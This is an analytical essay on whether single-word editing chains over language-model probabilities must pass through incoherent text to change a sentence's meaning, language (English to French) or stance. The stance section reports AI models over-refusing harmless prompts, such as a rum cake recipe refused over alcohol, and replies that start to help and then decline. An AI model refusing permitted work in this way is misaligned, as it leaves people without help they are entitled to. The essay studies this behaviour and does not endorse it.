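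The ratio corresponds to a rise of about 26 nats, but much of that may come from the penalty. The original sentence breaks one rule, since it doesn't begin with a question word. Removing "is" leaves it without an auxiliary verb, which breaks a second rule, so the penalty multiplies its score by another small factor, $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues mention $10^{-10}$ as a typical value of $\beta$. If that value applied here, the penalty would account for 23 of the 26 nats, and the language model for only about 3, a factor of 17. That seems plausible, because "Paris located in France" reads like a headline. The language-model score is also only roughly a text probability, because it comes from BERT. The example is therefore good evidence that a chain with strict rules can get stuck, but weak evidence about how improbable the intermediate text is under a language model.

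Zhang and colleagues also write that barriers on every path are "easy to verify", but they assert this without a proof. A single insertion makes me doubt it, or at least the height of the first barrier:

 adding "Which" at the front gives "Which Paris is located in France?", a sensible question that satisfies every rule. It isn't the question the chain was meant to reach, and the rest of the way may still be blocked. But a chain can leave the original statement without ever deleting "is".

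In their experiments, the single-word chain had 300 steps to turn a few keywords into a question containing all of them, and 18% of its sentences satisfied the rules. A sampler that searches over changes to three words at once reached 93% in 100 steps. For commands such as "Turn on the lights", the single-word chain reached 91% and the three-word sampler 98%. A command mainly needs a verb at the front, which one edit can supply, but a question needs coordinated changes to put two kinds of word in the right places.

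### Reversing a claim with one word

Plenty of sentences change their meaning without any of this trouble. Replacing "likes" with "hates" turns "She likes it" into "She hates it", and inserting "never" turns "She drinks coffee" into "She never drinks coffee". Both results are fluent, so an isolated claim may have almost no barrier between it and its opposite. The barrier can return when other sentences give reasons for the claim. Consider this text:

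> Maya loves her new flat. The street is quiet. The rooms are bright. She sleeps well there.

Four replacements turn it into a complaint:

> Maya hates her new flat. The street is noisy. The rooms are dark. She sleeps badly there.

Every intermediate text is grammatical, and each sentence is fine on its own. But if the editor changes only "loves", Maya hates a quiet, bright flat where she sleeps well. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of sentences that disagree about the flat adds 2 nats. The first replacement creates three such pairs, which add 6 nats. The second raises the total to four pairs, or 8 nats, the third lowers it to 6 nats, and the fourth brings it to zero. The barrier is 8 nats whatever the order of the replacements, so the half-changed text is about 3,000 times less probable than the original.

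If the three reasons depend only on the opening claim, the order of the changes matters. Changing "loves" first still adds 6 nats, but changing one reason first and then the claim never adds more than 4. In both cases, the barrier grows with the number of reasons. With ten reasons, it would be 60 nats if every pair of sentences mattered and 10 if only the links to the claim did.

Real penalties may be smaller, since people do dislike flats on quiet streets. There is some direct evidence that neighbouring sentences constrain a negation. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), a simple classifier was given only the sentence before a negated one and predicted whether the negation would be a single word, several words or part of a word, as in "unhappy". It was right nearly 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The signal is weak, but it comes from one sentence and concerns the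 form of the negation, which probably matters less to the context than whether there is a negation at all.

Language models can also readily produce contradictions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair had two possible next words, one correct for each version. The models rated the correct word as more likely in 92–97% of the positive sentences but in only 45–58% of the negated ones, where chance is 50%. They produced statements such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

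The negation shifted the ratio of the two words' probabilities in the right direction in 95–98% of pairs, but often not far enough to reverse the preference. Zhou and colleagues trace much of the problem to late stages of the models' computation, which promote words associated with the negated concept. Disabling these stages raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 51% to 68%.

Inserting "not" into a text and leaving the old conclusion in place may therefore lower its probability only slightly. In about half of these cases, the false statement is more probable than the true one, so an editing chain can easily produce the contradiction and may then keep it. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may assign contradictions lower probabilities. Still, a self-contradictory text can be much more probable than an ungrammatical one.

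### Rewriting a story after its premise changes

*Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) tested word-by-word editing on texts whose sentences depend on one another. A program gets a five-sentence story whose second sentence has been changed, and has to adapt the last three with as few edits as possible. In one story, Kelly plays a Mario game, finally beats the last level and is happy. If the new second sentence says she never beat the game, the ending needs only two small changes, so that she never beats the last level and is sad.

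Their program, EDUCAT, runs for 100 steps with the same single-word moves as *CGMH*, but has two advantages over it. It tends to edit words that fit the old premise better than the new one, and its target distribution rewards endings that GPT-2 finds more probable after the new premise than after the old one. To measure the results, Chen, Gan and colleagues trained a separate model to judge whether an ending follows from the changed premise. They also measured the overlap with endings that people had written for the same task:

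| Source of the ending | Fit with the new premise | Overlap with human endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single-word chain (*CGMH*) | 29.80 | 41.34 |
| EDUCAT | 32.28 | 44.05 |
| GPT-2, writing freely | 54.21 | 1.39 |
| People | 80.56 | 64.76 |

Both chains stayed fairly close to the wording of the human endings but often failed to adapt the story. GPT-2 fitted the new premise better by writing a completely different ending. Human judges found the human-written ending more coherent than EDUCAT's in 64% of comparisons and less coherent in 12%, with the rest tied. EDUCAT made some sensible one-word changes, such as placing the sun lower in the sky when a story moved to the evening.

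Barriers are only one possible reason for the chains' poor scores. The task rewards small changes, 100 steps is a short run, and GPT-2's probabilities are a crude guide to whether an ending makes sense. When Chen, Gan and colleagues used a smaller version of their trained judge in the target distribution, the fit rose from 32.28 to 42.03 with the same single-word moves. Some of that gain may come from the similarity between the two judges, but the increase suggests that the original target was partly responsible for the low scores.

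## Changing the language: English to French

A negated sentence or an adapted story keeps most of its words, but a translation replaces nearly all of them. Take this pair:

> Marie sold 12 green apples at the school.
>
> Marie a vendu 12 pommes vertes à l'école.

The name and the number are the same in both languages, so an editor can leave them alone. "At", "the" and "school" correspond to "à", "l'" and "école", but French needs two words, "a vendu", for "sold". It also puts the adjective after the noun, so "pommes" stands where "green" was and "vertes" where "apples" was. "Vertes" has a feminine plural ending to agree with "pommes", and "l'" is the form that "la" takes before a vowel.

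If "l'" counts as a token of its own, seven edits turn the English sentence into the French one: six replacements and one insertion. There are 5,040 possible orders, which between them pass through 126 intermediate texts. Working from left to right produces these six:

| Text after each edit | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Marie a 12 green apples at the school | Little, since "a" alone means "has" |
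| Marie a vendu 12 green apples at the school | Little |
| Marie a vendu 12 pommes apples at the school | Word order: the apples appear twice and the colour is missing |
| Marie a vendu 12 pommes vertes at the school | Little |
| Marie a vendu 12 pommes vertes à the school | A French preposition before an English article |
| Marie a vendu 12 pommes vertes à l'school | Elision: "l'" before a consonant |

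Each of these has one join, if we ignore the shared name and number. The same seven edits in a scattered order create up to five joins, and each extra join usually makes a text less probable:

| Text after each edit | Joins | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marie sold 12 green vertes at the school | 2 | The colour appears twice, and "vertes" has no noun to agree with |
| Marie sold 12 green vertes at l'school | 4 | The same, plus the elision |
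| Marie a 12 green vertes at l'school | 5 | The same, with a French verb |
| Marie a 12 pommes vertes at l'school | 3 | The elision |
| Marie a 12 pommes vertes at l'école | 2 | An English preposition among French words |
| Marie a 12 pommes vertes à l'école | 0 | Good French, but Marie has the apples and hasn't sold them |

The extra French word, "a", would cause more trouble if it didn't mean "has". Replacing "sold" with "vendu" first would leave a participle without its auxiliary verb, while inserting "a" first would produce "Marie a sold". As with negation, a sampler that can only make replacements can't reach the longer sentence.

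### Mixed sentences that people really say

Some of these hybrids are things a bilingual person might say. Code-switching is alternating between languages in a conversation or a sentence. *Five surprising truths about language mixing* (Poplack, 2020) summarizes decades of recordings of nearly 500 speakers and 13 language pairs. Mixed material rarely exceeded 1% of what people said, and 95% of it was single words inserted into the other language. These words usually follow that language's grammar. One participant gave the English verb "groove" the French ending "-ais", and put "rap" after "show", as French word order requires.

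Longer switches follow a different rule, which Poplack (1980) called the equivalence constraint in *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*. Speakers tend to switch only where both languages allow the order of the words on either side. She tested this on the speech of 20 Puerto Ricans in New York. Spanish usually puts adjectives after nouns, as French does, so the constraint rules out "a car nuevo" (a new car). All 26 bilinguals in an earlier study rejected a sentence containing that phrase, although the sentence had other faults. Another rule, the free morpheme constraint, forbids switching between a word's stem and its ending, as in "eatiendo" for "eating".

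A rival theory holds that one language provides the frame of a sentence and the other fills slots in it. Under this theory, function words such as articles and prepositions can change language only as part of a larger phrase. Bhat, Choudhury and Bali (2016), in *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching*, turned this theory and the equivalence constraint into explicit rules and found that they can give opposite results. In Hindi, "Saturday is boring from that perspective" is "Shanivar neeras hai uss nazariye se", with "se" (from) at the end. The frame theory allows "Shanivar neeras hai that perspective se", because a whole phrase has changed language, but rules out "Shanivar neeras hai that nazariye se", where only "that" has changed. The equivalence constraint allows the second sentence but rules out the first, because English would put "from" before "that perspective".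 Bhat and colleagues conclude that each theory allows some unacceptable sentences and excludes some acceptable ones.

For Marie's apples, however, both theories allow the same route, which starts at the end of the sentence:

1. Marie sold 12 green apples at the école
2. Marie sold 12 green apples at l'école
3. Marie sold 12 green apples à l'école
4. Marie sold 12 apples à l'école
5. Marie sold 12 pommes à l'école
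6. Marie sold 12 pommes vertes à l'école
7. Marie a 12 pommes vertes à l'école
8. Marie a vendu 12 pommes vertes à l'école

Translating "school" before translating "the" avoids "l'school". Deleting "green" and inserting "vertes" later avoids the clash in word order, but it takes one extra edit and temporarily removes the colour. No text on this route has more than one join.

Linguists still disagree about how general such rules are. In *Linguistic constraints on intrasentential code-switching*, Berk-Seligson (1986) presented evidence from Spanish–Hebrew speakers against the equivalence constraint and argued that the constraint had seemed universal largely because Spanish and English have similar grammar. In *The second decade (1973–1983)*, Poplack (2013) replied that most of the proposed counterexamples involve single borrowed words, which the constraint was never meant to cover. The dispute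 matters less for English and French, because their word order is also similar.

But a mixed sentence can follow every rule and still be improbable, because most people write in one language at a time. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, searched 10 million tweets that Twitter had classed as French. About 350,000 (3.5%) seemed to contain at least two neighbouring words in each language. If a model matched those proportions, mixed tweets as a group would be about 28 times less probable than the rest, a difference of 3.3 nats. Any particular mixture of two given sentences would have only a tiny share of the group's probability, and mixing is probably rarer in more formal writing.

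### What a switch costs a language model

Sterner and Teufel also measured something close to a single step of an editing chain. They took mixed sentences from real speakers and moved the switch point by translating one word or short phrase next to it. One French–English tweet begins "still accurate mais je me contrôle mieux" (still accurate, but I control myself better), and its altered version begins "still précis mais". Both versions are hybrids, but the switch comes one word earlier in the altered one. The collection has up to 1,000 such sentence pairs for each of 11 language pairs.

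The smallest Llama model tested, with 1 billion parameters, gave the real French–English sentence a higher probability than the altered one in 63.0% of pairs. The largest, with 405 billion, did so in 75.4%, about the same as the one bilingual participant, who picked the real sentence in 75.1%. Even the largest model therefore gave the altered sentence the higher probability in about a quarter of pairs, and in those pairs a chain would readily move the join.

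The size of the difference depended on the kind of word. For German–English, the absolute difference in the largest model's log-probabilities averaged 3.8 when the altered word was an adjective, 5.5 for a verb and 7.9 for an auxiliary verb. If these are natural logarithms, moving the join past an adjective typically changes the probability by a factor of about 45, and moving it past an auxiliary by a factor of about 2,700. Function words produced clearly larger differences than other words in most language pairs, including French–English. The probability can therefore still change sharply from one step to the next on a path with a single join, because the join has to pass every word in the sentence, including the auxiliaries.

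Grammar accounts for much of this pattern. In *Code-Switching and Syntax*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) used the same kind of pairs to train a small program that received only the grammatical structure of each sentence and the language of each word. Although it learned only from German–English examples, it chose the real French–English sentence 74.7% of the time. Sterner and Teufel also point out that later evidence has refuted every specific theory of switching so far, so nobody has yet described these regularities correctly.

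Where people switch also depends on how predictable the next word is. *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design* (Bhattacharya, 2026) examined 1,476 sentences in which Chinese students in the United States had inserted English words into Chinese. Each had a full Chinese translation and a matching control, which was a sentence originally all in Chinese with a word in a similar grammatical position. A simple model trained on Chinese Wikipedia then gave each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits.

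The Chinese word at the switch point was only 1 bit more surprising than the matching word in the controls. The matching word was itself 3.41 bits more surprising than the controls' other words, or about a tenth as probable. Most of the 4.39-bit difference between the Chinese word at the switch point and those other words therefore comes from the position, and is there whether or not anyone switches. A Gibbs chain is more likely to change the word at such a position because the context constrains it less, but the replacement will usually be another Chinese word.

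Bhattacharya also scored the English words in full English translations of the sentences, after removing common jargon such as "lease" and "email". These words were 11.23 bits more surprising than average words in English Wikipedia. In recorded speech, the gap was 6.5 bits. People evidently don't switch to English just because the English word is more predictable. These figures don't measure the energy of a hybrid sentence, because the model scored only the all-Chinese and all-English versions.

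*Code Switching Language Model Using Monolingual Training Data* (2020) scored mixed Spanish–English text directly, using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprisal per token in nats. The perplexity was about 300 for a model trained only on Spanish, 245 for one trained only on English, and 83 for one trained on both. Although the two-language model's training data contained no mixed text, its average surprisal was more than 1 nat per token lower than that of either single-language model, or over 10 nats lower across a ten-token sentence. The barriers are therefore probably much lower for models trained on both languages, as most large ones now are, than for a model trained on either language alone.

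Training on mixed text can also teach a model where to expect a switch. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), small English–Spanish models had a perplexity of 16.6 when their training text switched languages within sentences and 23.9 when it switched between sentences. The paper suggests this is because switches within a sentence come with more local cues. The barrier between English and French therefore depends partly on how much bilingual conversation was in the model's training data.

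### How often models change language by themselves

Even without editing, a model writing from left to right occasionally mixes languages. Researchers call this language confusion, and how common it appears depends on what they count. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a measure that passes a response only if every line is in the intended language, while *TLPO* (2026) also reports the proportion of correct words. If one word of a 200-word response is in the wrong language, 99.5% of its words are correct, but the response fails the first measure.

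Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, asked models to translate text into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and counted responses with stray characters:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
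| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also can't detect English in a French answer, because both languages use the Latin alphabet. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that at points where a smaller Qwen model was liable to switch languages, the most probable token was from the wrong language 57% of the time, but a token from the right language was in the top three 99% of the time. At those points, switching languages makes the text only slightly less probable, or even more probable.

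Some models switch languages and don't switch back. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that most models reliably reasoned in the language requested, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B typically wrote a few coherent sentences in French and then continued in English. *OLA* (2026) found similar switches in the middle of a sentence or paragraph, with more in Qwen 2.5 than in the other models it tested. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that switches from Chinese to English were far more common than the reverse.

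### Why French stays French

These errors are uncommon because the text that models learn from mostly stays in one language. After "Marie a vendu", nearly all the likely next words are French, and each French word the model adds makes a French continuation even more likely. This keeps newly written text coherent, but it also keeps an editing chain stuck in one language.

In a simple model of text, each token is represented only by its language. The first token is equally likely to be English or French, and each later token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a different language from the one before it. About 99.8% of 20-token texts are then in a single language. A program that writes these texts from left to right produces French almost half the time and a mixture about once in 500 attempts.

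Now run Gibbs sampling on the same distribution, starting from an English text:

- A token in the middle has English on both sides, so the chain draws French there with a probability of only about one in 100 million.
- A token at either end has one neighbour, so the probability is 1 in 10,000. The chain picks an end position once in ten steps, and therefore leaves pure English about once in 100,000 steps.
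- The join can then drift in either direction at no cost, because the tokens beside it have one English and one French neighbour. But it starts next to the end of the text and usually disappears there. Only about one departure in 38 takes it all the way across.

The chain therefore takes about 4 million steps to get from English to French, even though the barrier is just 9.2 nats. If a switch were ten times less likely, the left-to-right program would still write French half the time, but the chain would take about 40 million steps.

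This calculation assumes that each token depends only on its neighbours. If a French opening instead keeps favouring French no matter how many English words follow, the barrier grows with the length of the text, as it did when every pair of tokens interacted. Qwen2.5-Math drifts into English, which suggests that recent words can outweigh the opening, at least in a model with a strong preference for English. When an Arabic translation returns to Arabic after one stray Chinese word, the opening has evidently kept its influence.

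### From "How are you?" to "How art thou?"

The same problem can arise between two varieties of English. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) considers turning "How are you?" into Shakespearean English. Changing "are" first gives "How art you?", which is ungrammatical, so a chain that changes one token at a time is likely to reject it. The paper uses this example to motivate a sampler that rewrites whole sentences. Changing "you" first doesn't help, because "How are thou?" has the same mismatch between verb and pronoun.

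The chain may not even reach the point of rejecting the edit, because the sampler that Forristal and colleagues criticize takes its suggestions from BERT, which was trained on modern English and will seldom propose "art" in that position. This problem is separate from the improbability of the intermediate sentence. A better source of suggestions would offer "art" more often but leave "How art you?" just as improbable.

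The same problem recurs in each sentence of a longer passage. When "How are you? Have you your book?" becomes "How art thou? Hast thou thy book?", each verb has to agree with its own pronoun. But the editor can convert one sentence at a time. The intermediate text, "How art thou? Have you your book?", is plausible because Shakespeare's characters sometimes use both "you" and "thou" to the same person.

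## Changing the stance: praise to blame, refusal to compliance

An editor can turn a passage into Shakespearean English one sentence at a time, because the choice of pronoun in one sentence hardly depends on the others. The sentences of a film review depend on one another more, because most of them support the same verdict. Replies to a request are similar, since they usually help throughout or decline throughout.

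### The smallest edits that reverse a review

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit 2,500 film reviews, half of them favourable, from praise to blame or blame to praise. Each review went to two editors, who had to keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some edits were tiny. One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another inserted "predictable" before a mention of a film's landscape. Others added sarcastic quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", or replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

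A whole review usually needs many such edits. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) measured how much people had changed in 76 reviews. They counted the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the old review into the new one, and divided by the old review's length. The average was 14.9%, or about 30 edits in a 200-word review. Their own program, which rewrites several consecutive words at a time, changed 17.9%.

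They also blanked out each word in turn and measured how well a masked model predicted it from the rest. The model did only about 1% worse on the reversed reviews, so these were nearly as fluent as the originals. But the comparison doesn't cover the unfinished reviews that a chain also has to pass through.

The edits fall in a small part of the text. *CORE* (2022), which describes a program for producing reversed reviews, notes that sentences about the plot or the cast often carry no verdict, and that human editors changed only a few sentences of a long review. Even so, two editors mostly changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of positions both editors changed by the number either changed. It averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. At 25.5%, two editors who each change 30 words have only about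 12 in common. There are evidently many ways to reverse a verdict, and a chain can take whichever is easiest.

Replacing words of praise with their opposites doesn't always work. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that minimal edits by earlier programs sometimes failed to reverse the verdict or produced odd phrases such as "racism was best".

A half-changed review may also combine praise and blame, as in "The plot is clever and the acting is wooden". Replacing "and" with "but" makes this an ordinary sentence, and plenty of real reviews are mixed. Mixed reviews can make the crossing much easier, because without them the halfway point could be very rare. Suppose there are only two kinds of review, favourable and unfavourable, which are equally common and each contain 20 words of judgement. In a favourable review, each of these words is independently ten times as likely to be favourable as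 unfavourable, and in an unfavourable review the odds are reversed. About 3 reviews in a million then have ten words of each sort, and a chain that changes one word at a time has to pass through one of these.

Now suppose that one review in five is mixed, with each word equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and that the rest are split equally between the other two kinds. Each number of favourable words from 0 to 20 then occurs in at least about 1% of reviews, so the chain no longer has to pass through a rare count. The barrier between a review with only favourable words and one with only unfavourable words falls only from 22 nats to 13, because it depends on the probability of single texts. Any particular mixture is still improbable, but there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the 20 words are favourable, and the chain can use any of them. A barrier can therefore overstate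 how hard a crossing is when there are many routes.

Real judgements depend on each other more than those in this example. A review that calls a film tedious and gives it 9 stars is odd even among mixed reviews.

### A refusal, an answer and their hybrids

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on prompt sets including XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. When the models always chose their most probable next token, they left 5% to 22% of these harmless prompts unanswered.

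Suppose someone asks for a rum cake recipe, and a model opens with a refusal 10% of the time because the cake contains alcohol. After refusing, it gives the recipe anyway once in 1,000 times. After opening with an answer, it declines once in 300 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each opening and each ending has only one wording:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Here is a simple rum cake. Cream the butter and sugar, then add the eggs, flour and rum. | 0.897 |
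| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. I don't give recipes that contain alcohol. | 0.0999 |
| Here is a simple rum cake. I don't give recipes that contain alcohol. | 0.003 |
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Cream the butter and sugar, then add the eggs, flour and rum. | 0.0001 |

If a chain could replace a whole opening or a whole ending in one move, the path with the lowest barrier in either direction would go through the third reply. From the refusal, changing the opening first follows this path and raises the energy by 3.5 nats, while changing the ending first would raise it by 6.9. From the full answer, the barrier is 5.7 nats. The barriers are higher with single-token moves, because each half also has to change one word at a time.

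The example assumes that a model is more likely to break off an answer than to follow a refusal with a recipe. This is plausible, because someone who has started to answer may remember a rule and stop, but refusing and then complying is a contradiction. The reverse could be true for a harmless request, since the model has little reason to keep refusing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models word their refusals, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide what the user wanted.

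Howard and colleagues counted the opposite case, in which a model begins as if to comply and then declines. They found this in 31 of 8,512 refusals, or 0.36%. In 29 of these, the model only offered to help before declining, and in the other two it provided part of what the user requested. The decline began after a median of 22 tokens.

To estimate the probability of such a turn, we also need the number of replies that opened as answers. The seven models gave about 10,000 replies that were not refusals. If all of these opened as answers, about 0.3% of such openings led to a refusal, close to the one in 300 assumed above. The true rate may be higher, since some of those replies probably opened in other ways. Howard and colleagues also stopped every reply at 128 tokens, so they would have missed any later turn.

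A single edit can reverse a reply's stance without making it useful. Replacing "can't" with "can" in "I can't help with that" gives "I can help with that", which is fluent but doesn't give the requested instructions.

### Why the opening settles most of the reply

Refusals tend to begin with similar wording. In one of Howard and colleagues' test sets, 87 of the 91 refusals by the model Qwen2.5-7B began with "I'm sorry, but I". After such an opening, nearly all probable continuations are refusals, much as text that begins in French usually continues in French.

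The decision seems to come even before these words. Howard and colleagues could use each model's internal state at the end of the prompt to predict whether it would refuse. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen refusal ranks above a randomly chosen non-refusal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.99 for all seven models.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that they could predict fairly well whether a reasoning model would refuse a prompt before it had written out its thinking. They gave four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, and had four classifiers vote on whether each reply was a refusal. They then trained a simple statistical program to predict the result from the model's internal state at the first thinking token. On the same scale,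 it scored between 0.84 and 0.95 when they assessed harmful and harmless prompts separately.

The token carried little of this information. With all the prompts pooled, predictions from the internal state scored 0.90–0.97, while predictions from the token's text scored 0.50–0.60. So an editor looking only at the first word of the thinking usually couldn't tell which way the model was leaning.

A prediction can be accurate even if later thinking sometimes changes the outcome, so Ri and colleagues also tested how often this happens. For each prompt they generated eight stretches of thinking, cut each one off at several points and generated eight replies from every cut. They measured disagreement among these replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. If refusal and compliance were equally likely, the measure would average 0.875. It was below 0.2 by the time the models had completed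 20% of their thinking. If every cut had the same refusal rate, fewer than about one reply in 16 would have gone against the majority.

When a chain edits replies to a fixed request, the request may nearly determine whether the model refuses. Either refusal or compliance then has very little probability, and a chain that never produces the unlikely kind of reply misses little. The barrier between them matters more when both have substantial probability.

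*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested such borderline prompts on a version of Llama-8B trained on the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. In many cases, the outcome was settled after the first sentence of thinking. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes, one consistently followed by compliance in 15 continuations and the other by refusal. A seemingly harmless paraphrase of the first sentence can therefore make it no longer fit the rest of the text.

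### Suppression and recovery after the opening

A model's training also affects what it does after it has started a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models that initially refused few requests and trained them on pairs of replies, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. They compared a standard method, which presents the pairs in random order, with a staged method that works from easy pairs to hard ones.

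They then took 200 unsafe replies and calculated the probability of each token, given the request and all the tokens before it. The suppression at position $t$ is the fall in the token's log-probability between the untrained model and the trained one:

$$\delta(t)=\ln p_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln p_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before position $t$. Over positions 20 to 100, the average suppression across the three models was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training. If these are natural logarithms, standard training typically made each unsafe token 27 times less probable, and staged training made it about 8,000 times less probable. The total over the 81 positions is roughly 270 nats for standard training and 730 nats for staged training.

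These figures compare two training methods, and even the standard one had a considerable effect well beyond the opening. Suppression makes the energy rise along the unwanted reply, so each token that an editing chain deletes from the end lowers the energy by several nats more than it would have before training. This makes it easier for the chain to leave such a reply, and much harder to write it one token at a time.

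Kumar and colleagues' measurement doesn't show where the lost probability went. Some may have gone to a shift towards refusal, and some to different wording of the same content.

Developers could raise the probability of one of the hybrids by training a model on replies that begin to comply and then decline. Suppose this training also affected the rum cake request by mistake, so that the model declined after one in five openings that began to answer, instead of one in 300. The hybrid's probability would rise from 0.003 to 0.18, and the full answer's would fall from 0.897 to 0.72. The barrier from answer to refusal would then drop from 5.7 nats to 1.4.

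The barrier in the other direction would disappear, because the hybrid would now be more probable than the full refusal. A program that writes from left to right never revises its opening, so it can use this change of course only to go from answering to declining. An editing chain can also use it to go from declining to answering, because both paths pass through the same hybrid. To keep the chain from moving towards the answer, training would also have to make the answer less probable, as suppression does.

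### Partial refusals and changes of mind

There are also fluent replies between a refusal and a full answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, distinguishes five kinds of reply, which might look like this for the rum cake:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | I can't help with that. |
| Refusal with an explanation | I can't help with that because the cake contains alcohol. |
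| Redirection | Would you like a recipe for lemon cake instead? |
| Partial compliance | A rum cake is a butter cake soaked in sweet syrup. |
| Full compliance | Cream the butter and sugar, then add the eggs, flour and rum. |

Partial compliance here means giving general information that the user can't act on. Li and colleagues instead define it as delivering a recognizable part of what the user requested. They collected 3,200 replies from 16 recent models to prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. About 4% were partially compliant, and 17% complied fully. The proportion may differ for harmless requests, but partial replies are much more common than a random mixture of two replies would be.

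Words such as "but" and "however" help make these replies fluent. "I can help with the cake, but I can't include the rum" reads more smoothly than the abrupt "Here is a simple rum cake. I don't give recipes that contain alcohol." It is also two word changes away from a full offer of help. Changing "can't" to "can" gives "but I can include the rum", which is only slightly odd, and changing "but" to "and" removes the oddity.

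Changes of mind are more common in the thinking of reasoning models than in their replies. Ri and colleagues generated four stretches of thinking for each of 500 prompts and had three other models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the stretches changed direction at least once. To find out whether a change mattered, the researchers cut the thinking off just before and just after it and generated 100 replies from each cut. Most changes had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused:

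| Model | Changes of direction per stretch of thinking | Changes that significantly affected the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

About three-quarters of the changes of direction came when at least 95% of the replies already fell on one side. A chain could therefore add a sentence such as "But this is only a cake" to the thinking and still have a refusal as the most probable reply. The text would then contain both stances while staying in the original mode. When a change of direction did affect the replies, it almost always pushed them the way its wording suggested, so a minority of these texts may lie between the two modes.

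Partial replies can help a chain move between refusal and compliance only if they are easier to reach from both modes than the modes are from each other. A reply that gives the whole recipe except the rum is only a few edits from the full answer, but it is still far from a one-line refusal because the chain has to write nearly all of the recipe one token at a time. The reply "I can help with the cake, but I can't include the rum" is near the refusal and far from the recipe. To get from one partial reply to the other, the chain has to pass through replies that stop in the middle of a sentence, such as "I can help with the cake. Cream the butter and", unless it can extend the recipe in a way that leaves a complete sentence after every edit.

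## Whether a fluent detour exists

A chain could get from a refusal to a recipe without broken sentences if every edit left a complete reply. Such a path would take more edits than writing the recipe straight out, but a chain can take long paths. So the claim that changing a text's meaning, language or stance *requires* crossing incoherent text can mean two things. The strong claim is that every path of single-token moves, however long, passes through text much less probable than the two texts it connects. The weak claim is that every short path does, where a short path has about as few edits as the change needs. A single long path of probable texts would refute the strong claim for a given pair, but not the weak one.

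### A way round for one sentence

The three edits that turned "She likes it" into "She does not like it" produced an ungrammatical string in every order. This path avoids one:

1. She likes it
2. She liked it
3. They liked it
4. They like it
5. They do like it
6. They do not like it
7. They did not like it
8. She did not like it
9. She does not like it

The strong claim is false for this pair of sentences, because a detour of eight steps instead of three keeps every sentence in good English. A present-tense verb needs an "-s" after "she" but not after "they", while "liked" and "did" go with either. The editor can therefore switch to the past tense, change the subject, and switch back to the present. Once the subject is "they", the verb is already in the form that has to follow "do", so the editor can add "do" without changing anything else.

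The weak claim is false for this example too. The three edits tried earlier all kept "like" as the main verb. If the editor instead replaces "likes" with "does", then inserts "like" and then "not", "She likes it" becomes "She does it", then "She does like it", then "She does not like it". All three edits produce grammatical sentences, so the earlier conclusion that only a longer route could avoid an ungrammatical step was too strong.

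Surrounding text makes both paths harder. Suppose the sentence comes from a short description:

> My sister has a new flat. She likes it. She sleeps well there.

By the third line of the long detour, the middle sentence is "They liked it", which has the wrong subject and the wrong tense for its two neighbours. If each mismatch with each neighbour adds 2 nats, the text is 8 nats above the original. The ungrammatical "She like it" might add 7, roughly what Güven and colleagues measured for a stranded "any", and that penalty hardly depends on what the other sentences say. Every further sentence about the sister adds another 4 nats to the detour, so the detour soon becomes the worse route. The editor could also change the other sentences to "they" and the past tense, but until it had changed them all, some would disagree with the rest.

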